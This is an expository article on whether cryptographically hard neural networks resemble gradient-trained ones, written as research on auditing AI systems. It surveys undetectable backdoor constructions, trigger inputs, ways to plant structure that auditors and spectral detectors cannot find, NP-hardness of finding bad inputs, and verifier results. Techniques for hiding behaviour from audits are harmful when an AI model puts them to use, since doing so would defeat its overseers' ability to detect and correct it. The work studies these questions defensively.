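# Do cryptographically hard neural networks resemble networks trained by gradient descent?

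## What is a cryptographically hard network, and what would it mean for a trained one to resemble it?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights, that turns a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, into an output such as a label or a score. A cryptographically hard network has weights that someone has chosen so that no efficient algorithm can answer a particular question about its behaviour, assuming that certain problems cryptography relies on are as hard as cryptographers believe. Theorists have proved that such networks exist, even with a single layer of internal units.

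Engineers usually make networks by gradient training instead, which starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error on examples. Nobody picks the final weights individually. Auditing an AI system means deciding from a network's weights, its outputs or both whether it has a specified unwanted behaviour. If trained networks share whatever makes the constructed ones hard, some audits will fail however well people design them. Otherwise, auditors will meet the danger described by the theorems only when someone has tampered with a network.

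### The network and its training

The simplest networks for which the question arises have one hidden layer. The input is a list of d numbers, x. Each hidden unit multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the products, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is a weighted sum of what the k hidden units produce:

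f(x) = a₁ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₖReLU(wₖ·x + bₖ)

Theorists also call this a depth-two network because they count layers of weights (the w's, then the a's) rather than layers of units. Each unit contributes a ramp that is flat on one side of a boundary and rises or falls steadily on the other, and the network computes the sum of these ramps.

Gradient training reduces the average error over a set of examples. It calculates how the error would change if each weight grew slightly, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Take the tiny network f(x) = a·ReLU(x) with a = 1, and one example in which the input 2 should give 6. The output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The error falls at a rate of 16 per unit increase in a, so a step of 0.05 times that rate moves a to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the squared error is 5.76. Real training adjusts every weight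 at once and repeats this many times. The steps depend only on the error on the examples, so nothing in the procedure favours building or removing a behaviour that affects none of them.

### A behaviour too narrow for sampling

Three hidden units are enough to make a behaviour that tests can easily miss:

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − 2ReLU(x − 1.01) + ReLU(x − 1.02)

When x is below 1, all three units output zero. Between 1 and 1.01 only the first ramp is active, and the output rises to 0.01. Between 1.01 and 1.02 the second ramp, which has weight −2, brings the output back down to zero at the same rate. From 1.02 onward the three ramps cancel. At x = 5, the sum is 4 − 7.98 + 3.98 = 0. The function is therefore a small bump between 1 and 1.02 and zero everywhere else. Multiplying the three output weights by 100 makes the bump 1 unit high without widening it.

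If an auditor tests this network on random inputs from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about one input in 209 lands on the bump. A hundred tests miss it 62 per cent of the time, though a thousand will very probably find it. If the designer moves the bump to the strip between 6 and 6.02, the chance per test drops to roughly one in nine billion. More input coordinates make the auditor's task harder. With ten coordinates and thirty hidden units, the designer can add up ten copies of the taller bump, one for each coordinate, and count an output above 9.5 as the bad behaviour. The output exceeds 9.5 only when all ten coordinates are close to 1.01, which happens for fewer than one in 10²⁶ random Gaussian inputs.

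*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the same weakness in a commercial setting. A bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications and checks it on held-out cases. The check shows that the classifier is accurate on typical applicants, but it will not reveal that changing a few digits in the requested amount guarantees approval. A trigger is an input, or a change to an input, that brings out such hidden behaviour.

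Sampling misses the bump, but an auditor who can see the weights can read off the numbers 1, 1.01 and 1.02, evaluate the function at those three points, and know everything about it. Narrowness alone therefore doesn't make a network cryptographically hard. In higher dimensions, there can be far more to check. A hundred hidden units, each attached to its own input coordinate, can be on or off in 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, which is too many to check one by one. The hardness theorems concern networks for which, under the stated assumptions, no method does much better than checking every combination.

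### What "hard" means

In this literature, a method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is worst-case hard when no efficient method solves every instance. One example is the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list of whole numbers add up to a given target. Nobody knows an efficient method that works for every list, and most computer scientists think there is none. But many lists are easy. If all the numbers are even and the target is odd, the answer is no. If the numbers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the target's binary digits give the answer directly.

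Average-case hardness is stronger than worst-case hardness. It means that no efficient method solves more than a small share of the instances drawn from a stated distribution. Factoring shows why the distribution matters. Half of all whole numbers are even, so a method that tries only the divisor 2 succeeds on half of them. But for almost any two random primes of a few hundred digits each, no publicly known method for ordinary computers can recover them from their product in reasonable time. Cryptography needs this kind of hardness because people generate their keys at random and need almost every key to be hard to break. The distinction matters when an auditor reads the theorems, because a worst-case result about networks can hold even if every network that anyone actually trains is easy to audit.

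Telling two distributions apart can also be hard. Suppose a fair die rolls a six one time in six and a loaded die does so one time in five. A test that classifies a die as loaded whenever it rolls a six will do so slightly more often for the loaded die. The difference between the two rates, here 1/30, is called the test's advantage. More rolls allow a larger advantage. In 3,600 rolls, the fair die gives about 600 sixes and the loaded die about 720, so a test with a cutoff at 660 sixes has an advantage of about 0.99. Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable when no efficient test gets a noticeable advantage, even with many samples.

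Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes two distributions. One is a ball of Gaussian points. The other, nicknamed "Gaussian pancakes", looks like the same ball from almost every angle, but from one secret direction the points fall into stripes. An observer could find the stripes in three dimensions by turning the cloud around, but in a thousand dimensions there are far too many directions to try. The underlying problem is continuous learning with errors (CLWE), which is to detect a hidden direction from Gaussian points and the noisy fractional part of each point's scaled projection onto that direction.

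There is unusually good reason to believe that CLWE is hard. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) relies on an earlier proof that an efficient method for solving random CLWE instances would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating the length of the shortest vector in any lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). Therefore, if the lattice problem is hard for quantum algorithms in the worst case, CLWE is hard on average.

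*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) uses a stricter standard, in which distributions over networks are statistically close, so even a test with unlimited computing time has only a small advantage in telling them apart.

### Four things an auditor might be trying to do

Discussions of whether networks are "hard to audit" often conflate four tasks, and a proof about one may not apply to another.

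**Existence.** The auditor holds the weights and wants to know whether any permitted input produces a bad output. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) states this problem exactly. One set of linear inequalities describes the permitted inputs, another describes the bad outputs, and the auditor must decide whether some input satisfies the first set while its output satisfies the second. For the original bump, with permitted inputs between 0 and 2 and bad outputs of at least 0.005, the answer is yes, because x = 1.01 gives 0.01. Testing alone can never show that the answer is no. The standard is strict, because one bad input makes the answer yes even if nobody would ever come across it.

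**Learning from examples.** In the setting of Li and colleagues, a learner cannot inspect the weights. It receives Gaussian inputs, each paired with the network's output plus a little random noise, and must predict the output on fresh inputs. Weak learning requires only that the learner do slightly better than a predictor that ignores the input and always answers with the average output. An auditor who can reach a network only through a public interface is in a similar position, but can usually choose the queries. An auditor who has the weights can already predict the output perfectly by running the network, so hardness of learning alone does not protect anything in the weights from that auditor.

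**Detecting tampering.** Goldwasser and colleagues compare an honest training procedure with one that returns a network and a secret key. The key's owner can change the network's classification of any input by altering the input slightly. An auditor receives a network and must say which procedure produced it. In the black-box version, the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs; in the white-box version, the auditor can also see the weights. Neither version tests whether the honest network is any good. *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard*, an informal web essay, cautions against reading too much into the task for this reason, since modern models already have many inputs that produce bad outputs and a detector of inserted backdoors does not look for them. Goldwasser and colleagues do see a practical difference, because exploiting a planted weakness requires the key, whereas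 anyone may find and exploit a naturally occurring one.

An auditor can check each input at run time instead of judging the network as a whole. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f. A trigger x\* is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker produces a second function f\* that differs from f on x\* but on no more than a small fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, and has to tell which. The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it could take any two functions that differ on it but agree almost everywhere else, and the defender would have no way to tell which one was the altered version.

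One task can be feasible even when a related one is not. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a classifier's outputs over randomly perturbed copies of an input can neutralise a backdoor that no efficient inspection would find. This works when the correct answer varies smoothly with the input and the trigger changes the input much less than the added noise does. Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient run-time detection is possible wherever efficient learning is, but that the reverse does not hold in general.

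### Three senses of "resemble"

Gradient training begins from random weights, so it produces a distribution over networks. A trained network might resemble a hard one in that its weights come from a similar distribution. If the two distributions were computationally indistinguishable, any efficient audit would return each verdict at about the same rate on both. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a network that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, even though every input is close to one that the network misclassifies. Where such a network is possible, no efficient test that accepts the robust network can certify robustness. But their white-box proofs cover networks whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. Modern training adjusts every layer, and Quanta Magazine describes it as a large open question whether this erases a pattern hidden in the starting weights.

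A trained network could also resemble a hard one in its mechanism. The black-box backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues runs a checking routine beside the ordinary classifier. The routine looks for a valid digital signature, a string that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce, and takes over the output when it finds one. A trained network would have a similar mechanism if its weights contained a check that almost no input passes and that changes the output when one does, even if those weights looked nothing like the constructed network's. The check might also be easy for an auditor to find, as the bump is.

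Last, a trained network might simply be as hard to audit as a cryptographically hard one, whatever the cause. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post by the Alignment Research Center, notes that most trained networks remain largely obscure to the people who try to reverse-engineer them. This is evidence of difficulty, but it is weaker than a theorem. Better tools may well explain a network that current tools can't, while an efficient method for solving CLWE would undermine much of modern cryptography. Auditors ultimately care about difficulty, and similar weights and mechanisms matter because they are reasons to expect it.

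### Two views of what training can produce

One objection is that the theorems are irrelevant to trained networks because training does not build cryptography. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports this objection as "SGD is not a cryptographer", where SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient training. Bogdanov and colleagues explain why someone might think so: nearly all cryptographic schemes depend on exact arithmetic in rigid algebraic structures, small changes can destroy their security, and models that learn from noisy data do not easily express such arithmetic. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, add that networks can represent functions that gradient training cannot efficiently learn, such as whether an unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones.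 The tasks on which training succeeds must have some structure that those functions lack.

The opposing view is that training is a powerful search and may find structure that defeats auditors without anyone intending it. Such structure need not be as exact as a cipher. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their own cryptographic construction, but find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in some informal sense. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* goes further and hypothesizes that standard safety training can itself have the same effect as an adversary.

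Some hardness arises from randomness alone, without design or search. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that, if the lattice assumptions hold, a random Gaussian matrix of the kind engineers use to compress data has pairs of different integer inputs with nearly equal outputs that no efficient algorithm can find. *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2025) proposes networks with random weights as candidates for a similar kind of hardness, in some settings without relying on lattice assumptions. Whether such pairs should worry an auditor depends on the behaviour at issue. It would be a serious fault if a recognition system could not tell two different faces apart, but it might not be one if a network confused two meaningless strings of integers.

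## Can a one-hidden-layer network hide something from an auditor who holds its weights?

An auditor who holds a network's weights can compute its output on any input, but that does not always reveal what the network can do. Some one-hidden-layer networks that encode a logic puzzle give a bad output only on inputs that no known efficient method can find. Theorists have also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that someone who controls the random starting weights can leave a secret structure in a network that no efficient test can detect, though this proof covers only networks whose first layer is never trained.

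### Writing a logic puzzle as a network

The proof that bad inputs can be hard to find starts from a puzzle called 3SAT. The puzzle has variables that can each be true or false, and clauses that each list three conditions on them. A clause holds if at least one of its conditions does. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause hold. A small case has three variables and two clauses:

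(A or B or not C) and (not A or B or C)

The first clause fails only when A and B are false and C is true. The second fails only when A is true and B and C are false. The other six of the eight assignments satisfy both clauses. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ assignments, and nobody knows an efficient method that works on every formula.

The informal essay *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* gives a simple way to turn any such formula into a one-hidden-layer network. It represents true by +1 and false by −1. Since an input can be any number, each variable gets four hidden units that together reward only those two values:

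g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 2ReLU(x − 1) − 2ReLU(−x − 1)

Between −1 and 1, g(x) is the distance of x from zero, so g(0.5) = 0.5 and g(1) = 1. Above 1, the third unit switches on and g(x) falls, with g(1.5) = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and g(3) = 3 − 4 = −1. Negative inputs give the same values as positive ones, so g(−x) = g(x). The maximum value of g is therefore 1, reached only at x = 1 and x = −1.

Each clause gets one further unit, which lowers the output when the clause fails. For the first clause that unit contributes −ReLU(−a − b + c − 2), where a, b and c are the inputs for A, B and C. If all three conditions fail, then −a, −b and c are all 1. Their sum is 3, and subtracting 2 leaves a penalty of 1. If at least one condition holds, the sum is at most 1 and the unit outputs zero. The complete network for the small puzzle has fourteen hidden units:

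f(a, b, c) = g(a) + g(b) + g(c) − ReLU(−a − b + c − 2) − ReLU(a − b − c − 2)

Suppose the bad behaviour is an output of at least 3. Setting all three variables to true solves the puzzle. At (1, 1, 1) the g terms add up to 3 and both penalty units receive −3, so they subtract nothing and the output is 3. Making A and B false and C true breaks the first clause. At (−1, −1, 1) the g terms again add up to 3, but the first penalty unit receives 1, so the output is 2. Inputs between −1 and 1 also fall short of 3. At (0, −1, 1), for example, both penalties are zero, but g(0) is also zero, so the output is again 2. The g terms never add up to more than 3 and the penalties only subtract, so the output reaches 3 exactly when the inputs encode a solution to the puzzle.

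A formula with n variables and m clauses needs 4n + m hidden units and a threshold of n, and a computer can construct the network quickly. An efficient method for deciding whether a given one-hidden-layer network has a bad input would therefore also solve 3SAT efficiently.

### What follows from the reduction, and what does not

Sälzer and Lange prove the result rigorously. They first published it in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). A problem is in NP if a short hint lets anyone confirm a "yes" answer efficiently. It is NP-complete if, in addition, an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every other problem in NP. Sälzer and Lange show that searching for a bad input is NP-complete, even when the network has one hidden layer and one output and each condition limits a single input or output. Their version represents false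 and true as 0 and 1 and needs only 2n + m hidden units.

Katz and colleagues had already claimed the general result in 2017, in the paper that introduced Reluplex, an early verification program, but their proof had gaps. Sälzer and Lange point out that the part of the construction meant to force each input close to 0 or 1 also accepts values in between, such as one half. A network could then reach its bad output on an input that matches no assignment of true and false. The earlier proof also set no limit on how many digits the hint might need.

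For the hint, Sälzer and Lange use a list of which hidden units are on and which are off. Once that list is fixed, the network is a linear function, and finding a bad input becomes a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently. The difficulty comes from the number of possible lists, which is at most 2ᵏ for a network with k hidden units, so an auditor can check a network with few units exhaustively. The bump network described earlier has three units and at most eight lists. A hard network also needs many input coordinates, because with only one, k units divide the line into at most k + 1 pieces. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard even when every weight and bias takes one of three values (one negative, zero and one positive), although the networks in that proof have eight layers.

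The essay that presents the fourteen-unit construction describes NP-hard problems as "exponentially hard in the worst case", but no one has proved this. Most computer scientists expect that no efficient algorithm exists for NP-complete problems, but this is the open P versus NP question. Even if none exists, the time needed might grow faster than any polynomial in the problem's size but slower than exponentially.

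Hardness for one hidden layer carries over to deeper networks because extra layers can copy a number forward. Two ReLU units are enough to copy a value v, since ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v) = v. Anyone can therefore extend the puzzle network to any depth without changing what it computes, so a method that could audit every deep network could also audit every shallow one. This result applies to whole classes of networks, and a particular deep network may still be much easier to audit than a particular shallow one.

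This is a worst-case result, so a typical network may still be easy to audit. The networks in the proof have weights such as 1 and −2 laid out clause by clause, and nothing in the proof suggests that gradient training would produce such a layout. Many of the puzzles are also easy, because a formula with few clauses and many variables usually has so many solutions that a computer finds one quickly. The essay mentions a conjecture that detection is easy on average when no adversary has altered the distribution of networks, but gives no argument for it.

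### How far verifiers get with trained networks

Programs called verifiers try to determine exactly whether any permitted input produces a bad output. The best of them combine two techniques. The first, bound propagation, calculates a range for each hidden unit that contains the unit's input for every permitted input to the network. A unit is always on if its whole range is positive and always off if its whole range is negative. In the bump network with permitted inputs between 2.9 and 3.1, for example, all three units are always on and their ramps cancel, so the verifier can establish without searching that the output is always zero.

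If the permitted inputs run from 0 to 2 instead, each of the three units is on for some inputs and off for others. The verifier then uses the second technique, branch and bound. It picks an undecided unit, splits the problem into a case where the unit is on and a case where it is off, and calculates tighter ranges for each. It repeats this until it has settled every case or run out of time. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with each undecided unit. But when the permitted set is small, the first technique often settles most units before any splitting.

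An annual competition measures how well neural network verification tools work. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. Two of the problem sets use networks with one hidden layer.

The first set consists of 3SAT puzzles written as networks, in a form close to the construction above. The formulas are random, with 2 to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable, and half of them have solutions. Four tools answered all 100 problems correctly, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds each. So networks from a family that is hard in the worst case can be easy in practice, at least at this size. Ordinary 3SAT programs also solve random formulas with 100 variables easily, so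 the result is consistent with the theorem.

The second set, safeNLP, uses trained networks with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units that classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user is asking a chatbot whether it is human. The task in each problem is to determine whether any point in a box of inputs gets the wrong label, where the box contains many rewordings of one sentence. Two tools settled all 1,080 problems within 20 seconds each. They proved 418 boxes free of errors and found a wrongly labelled point in the other 662, even though the designers had trained the networks to resist such errors. A point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence, so some of those errors may never occur in use.

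Larger networks are harder to verify. In one set of 60 problems on six seven-layer image classifiers, the best tool solved 38. The set's designer deliberately included difficult cases from a pool of 60,000 problems. On that pool, α,β-CROWN failed to finish within 1,000 seconds on 5 per cent of problems overall and on 14 per cent for one of the networks. These networks were trained with a method meant to make verification easier. On two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN solved 123 of 200 problems. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this needs confirmation. The designers had filtered out most problems with a known bad input, so there is little chance of catching a tool that wrongly reports that none exists.

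SoundnessBench is the benchmark closest to an audit for hidden behaviour. Its networks contain bad inputs hidden so that the usual search, which follows the network's gradients towards worse outputs, would tend to miss them. A deliberately basic tool that relies on this search found none. The verifier α,β-CROWN found 45 across the 60 problems, though the judges also counted one of its answers as wrong. A verifier can therefore find narrow, deliberately hidden behaviour even when a simpler search misses it.

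The difficulty of analysing a network also depends on how its function is written as weights, so an auditor cannot infer it from the network's behaviour alone. Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided units. On a set of 120 problems that includes both rewritten networks and some of the originals, two tools solved every problem, while another solved 68 per cent.

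These successes do not yet amount to an audit of a modern AI system. Many of the problems cover only a small region around one known input, but a trigger could be anywhere. The auditor must also express the bad behaviour as inequalities on the outputs, which is easy for "the network ranks the wrong label first" and much harder for "the advice is dangerous". A verdict that no bad input exists is only as reliable as the tool that produced it, and the judges counted 86 of one well-placed tool's answers on safeNLP as wrong. Ladner and colleagues list machine-checkable proofs as a goal for future competitions.

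### Networks that are hard for almost every random choice

The same reduction can produce networks that are hard to search on average. Multiplying two numbers in binary is a fixed sequence of logical steps, so a 3SAT formula can express the condition that two unknown numbers greater than 1 multiply to a given N. The corresponding one-hidden-layer network gives its bad output only on inputs that encode factors of N. If N is the product of two large random primes, finding a bad input means factoring N, which is hard for almost every choice of primes. The auditor may know that a bad input exists and still be unable to find it.

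The signature-checking backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues similarly prevents even someone who can read every weight of the altered network from efficiently finding an input on which it differs from the original, unless that person has the secret key or can forge signatures. Their neural-network version needs a depth of at least four, so it does not fit in a single hidden layer.

In both cases the auditor can still see that something is wrong. A network that encodes a multiplication puzzle has weights in a conspicuous pattern, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights. An auditor who finds either one can reject the network without finding the input that triggers it. To get past this auditor, a tamperer has to make the altered weights look like those of an untampered network.

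### Planted structure in random cosine features

Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for a method called random-feature learning. The engineer draws the first layer of weights at random and never changes it. Training adjusts only the output weights. In their main example the hidden units apply a cosine instead of ReLU, and the network classifies an input by the sign of a sum:

h(x) = sign(w₁cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘcos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)))

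In the honest version, each coordinate of each weight vector gᵢ comes independently from a standard Gaussian, and each shift bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. In the altered version, the weight vectors come from a form of the "Gaussian pancakes" distribution. Their projections onto one secret direction, the key, fall into narrow, evenly spaced bands. Whoever holds the key can use these bands to reverse the sign of every cosine at once, which reverses the classification.

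No efficient test can distinguish the two resulting networks if continuous learning with errors is hard. To prove this, suppose some efficient auditor could tell altered networks from honest ones. Someone could then find out whether a batch of vectors was Gaussian or banded by using the batch as a first layer, training the output weights in the normal way, and giving the finished network to the auditor. The auditor's verdict would reveal which kind of batch it was, and so would solve a problem that cryptographers believe has no efficient solution.

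This guarantee holds even if the auditor has the training data as well as the weights. It also covers any efficient way of training the output weights, including methods designed to make classifiers robust, as long as the sum inside the sign function is never extremely close to zero. The key's owner needs to change only about dᵋ of an input's d coordinates, where ε can be any fixed positive number. If an input has a million coordinates and ε is one third, the owner needs to change about 100 of them. But the theorem describes what happens as d grows, and it does not give the size at which detection becomes impractical for a real network.

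Spectral methods, an existing family of detection methods, look for directions in which a network's internal values vary unusually. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that these methods cannot find the bands unless they also break the underlying cryptographic problem. This is because the projections still follow a bell curve overall, with nearly the right average and spread, and only the fine pattern of gaps reveals the secret direction.

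The construction also has weaknesses. An observer who sees one input altered by the key's owner can then exploit the backdoor on other inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues do not show that the key gives its owner an advantage over others, and Bogdanov and colleagues report that in this construction it gives none, because someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial inputs that work even better. The tampering would be undetectable, but an auditor worried about misuse would already have had reason to reject the honest network.

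### The version for ReLU units

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for one-hidden-layer networks with random ReLU units. It relies on a different problem, sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), which here means deciding whether a cloud of Gaussian points is round or slightly stretched along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. The first-layer weight vectors form a round cloud in the honest network and a slightly stretched one in the altered network. Whoever holds the key can use the stretched direction to raise the network's output selectively.

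The evidence for this second guarantee is weaker. The guarantee for the cosine network rests on the worst-case hardness of lattice problems. The hardness of sparse PCA rests instead on the assumed difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network of connections. This assumption is about random instances, and it is not known to follow from the hardness of any worst-case problem. A known method also finds a hidden clique among n points in roughly n raised to the power log n time, which grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than 2ⁿ.

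In both constructions, the tamperer changes only the random numbers that go into the first layer and otherwise follows the honest training procedure exactly. A client who checked every later step would find nothing wrong, but certifying the random numbers would prevent this tampering.

### A guarantee against unlimited computing power

An auditor with unlimited time could defeat the guarantees of Goldwasser and colleagues by trying every possible secret direction. In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues published a construction that limits even this auditor. It applies to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random Gaussian matrix that compresses n input numbers to m numbers, where m is smaller than n. Engineers use such matrices because they shrink data while roughly preserving the distances between points.

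The other layers may be trained freely, as long as together they stretch or shrink distances by at most a bounded factor. An ordinary ReLU unit on its own breaks this condition because it turns every negative number into zero. A "leaky" ReLU, which scales negative numbers down instead, can satisfy it. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values in digital images usually are.

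Under these conditions, any test's advantage in telling an altered network from an honest one is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, this is √0.01, or 0.1. Even a perfect auditor would then flag an altered network at most about ten percentage points more often than an honest network. If the layer only halves the number of inputs, the bound is about 0.7, which gives the tamperer little protection. The advantage also need not be negligible, so an auditor with unlimited computing power who received many independently altered networks from one supplier could combine weak evidence from each to detect the tampering.

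Unlike the secret in the cosine network, this one lets its owner take any input and produce a very different input to which the network gives almost the same output. Random compressing matrices contain such pairs anyway, and the owner's advantage is knowing where one is. Even an exhaustive search would not reveal whether the network has a secret, because it would find such pairs in the honest network too.

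Bogdanov and colleagues also measure that advantage, which the earlier work did not. They compare the smallest gap between two outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve with the gap that the owner can guarantee. With 10,000 inputs compressed to 100, and again ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the outsider's gap is about 10²⁷ times the owner's, divided by how much the later layers can distort distances. This part of the theorem does need cryptographic assumptions, since an outsider with unlimited time could search for close pairs directly.

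They also built a small demonstration with pictures of clothing, in which their network represented an ankle boot as much more similar to an altered image of that boot than to another randomly chosen ankle boot. A company could also use the same secret legitimately, by revealing it to prove that it had trained a particular network, so an auditor who learned that a network contained planted structure would still have to find out what it was for.

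### The missing reference distribution

"Undetectable" in these theorems always means indistinguishable from the output of a particular honest procedure. The proofs work because that procedure draws every first-layer weight from a known Gaussian, so a mathematician can compare an altered layer with it exactly. That comparison isn't available when the first layer is trained, because nobody has a formula for the distribution of trained weights. They depend in a complicated way on the data, the order of the examples, the step size and the starting point.

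If the tampering happens before training, in the random starting weights, the argument about the code-breaker still applies, because anyone can use a batch of vectors as starting weights, train all the layers, and show the result to an auditor. No efficient auditor can distinguish networks that started with tampered weights from networks that didn't, assuming that the rest of the training is identical. But the secret may stop working after training. The key to the cosine network works because the weight vectors lie in narrow bands, and the bands will blur if training moves the vectors by distances comparable to the gaps between bands. Whether an undetectable backdoor can survive training is still an open question. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature check can survive it. Ordinary examples never set off the check, so with suitable units they produce no gradient that would change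 its weights, but anyone who reads those weights can see the check.

If the tampering happens after training, the structure can work as intended because no later step disturbs it. But to prove that it is hidden, the tamperer would have to show that the altered weights resemble those that training would have produced, and no formula describes those weights. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by choosing a more convenient honest procedure for comparison. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 construction by Kalavasis and colleagues that extends undetectable backdoors to a wider class of networks and to language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten forms of two equal-sized programs with the same behaviour. In that construction, even the honest networks must contain obfuscated programs, which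 ordinary training does not put there. Bogdanov and colleagues also mention a 2026 result for already trained image classifiers, based on sparse PCA and on assumptions different from their own. That result also has to specify an honest network for comparison.

If a layer's weights are supposed to be random Gaussian, the auditor knows they should be spread equally in every direction, so a stretched direction would be evidence of tampering if the auditor could find it. In a trained layer, stretched directions are normal, because training tends to strengthen the weights along directions that help with the task. Even an auditor who could solve sparse PCA instantly would not know which of these directions to suspect.

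The auditor could train comparison networks, but each one requires a full training run with the original data and settings. Twenty such networks would be a small sample from a distribution over millions of weights. If the inspected network differed from all twenty, the cause might be a planted structure or a different step size in training.

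## Are networks with typical weights also hard to learn from examples?

An auditor who sees only a network's inputs and outputs has to learn its behaviour from examples. Li and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption about lattices, no efficient method can do this for every one-hidden-layer network, even with Gaussian inputs. The networks in their proof have very unusual weights, because every hidden unit responds to the input along the same direction. Efficient methods do exist when the weight vectors point in clearly different directions and the inputs are Gaussian. Typical weights do not help if someone can choose the inputs to suit the weights, and they probably do not help in deeper networks.

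### The CLWE problem

Continuous learning with errors (CLWE) starts from a secret direction w, a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions. Each sample consists of a Gaussian point x and a number z:

z = γ(w·x) + ξ mod 1

Here w·x is the projection of x onto the secret direction, γ is a frequency, ξ is a little Gaussian noise, and "mod 1" keeps only the fractional part. If γ is 20 and the projection is 0.33, the product is 6.6, so z is 0.6 plus noise. Projections of 0.38 and 0.43 give 7.6 and 8.6, so z is again about 0.6. The task is to decide whether a batch of samples came from this procedure or from one that picks each z at random between 0 and 1, regardless of x.

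The z values alone don't distinguish the two cases, because they are spread almost perfectly evenly in both. An observer who guessed w could compute the projections and check whether z follows them, but in 100 dimensions, at frequency 20, a pattern appears only if the guess is within about two degrees of w. Covering every direction that closely takes more than 10¹⁴⁰ guesses.

The link between CLWE and short lattice vectors is the reason to expect no shortcut. The lattice problem, GapSVP, is to decide whether a given lattice's shortest nonzero vector is shorter than a given length t or at least α times t, where α is the size of the gap. Bruna and colleagues proved the link in 2021. Their proof requires a gap that grows as a fixed power of the dimension d. It covers frequencies of at least 2√d, which is 20 when d is 100, and noise that shrinks no faster than a fixed power of 1/d.

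Researchers have proved GapSVP NP-hard only for smaller gaps, so its hardness for the gap used here is a separate assumption. That assumption has held up well, since Li and colleagues still treat the LLL algorithm of 1982 as the state of the art, and LLL is guaranteed to work only when the gap grows exponentially with the dimension.

### A wave made of ramps

A one-hidden-layer network can contain a CLWE secret because ReLU units can add up to a wave. Four units make one period:

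ReLU(t) − 2ReLU(t − 1/4) + 2ReLU(t − 3/4) − ReLU(t − 1)

As t goes from 0 to 1, this sum rises to 1/4, falls to −1/4 and returns to zero. It then stays at zero. If another period follows, its first unit is ReLU(t − 1), which cancels the last unit of the previous period. Each extra period adds two units, so n periods need 2n + 2 units.

The designer hides a direction w by replacing t with γ(w·x). In 100 dimensions, at frequency 20, projections from −3 to 3 cover 120 periods, so the network needs 242 units. About 99.7 per cent of Gaussian inputs have projections in this range, and the network outputs zero on the rest. A learner with a million examples would see about 2,700 inputs from outside the range, and their zero outputs would reveal that the wave has stopped. The proof therefore uses a range wide enough that a learner will almost never see an input outside it. Extending the range to ±6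 takes 482 units and leaves only about two inputs in a billion outside.

All 482 units have the same weight vector, γw. They differ only in their biases and output weights.

### From a learner to a code-breaker

Li and colleagues prove a theorem about weak learning from Gaussian inputs and slightly noisy outputs. The Gaussian noise can be as small as any fixed power of 1/d, and the learner only has to beat a constant guess by a margin that is also a fixed power of 1/d. The theorem requires the number of hidden units to grow faster than √(d log d). An efficient learner that could do this for every such network would give an efficient quantum algorithm for GapSVP with a polynomial gap.

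The proof turns the learner into a test for CLWE. The test applies the wave to each z in a batch of CLWE samples and uses the results as labels. Because the wave repeats with period 1, it doesn't matter that z lacks the whole-number part of γ(w·x), and each label matches the wave network's output apart from noise. The test then trains the learner on part of the batch and checks its predictions on the rest. The learner beats the constant guess if the samples contain a secret direction, but fails if each z is random, because nothing can predict the labels in that case.

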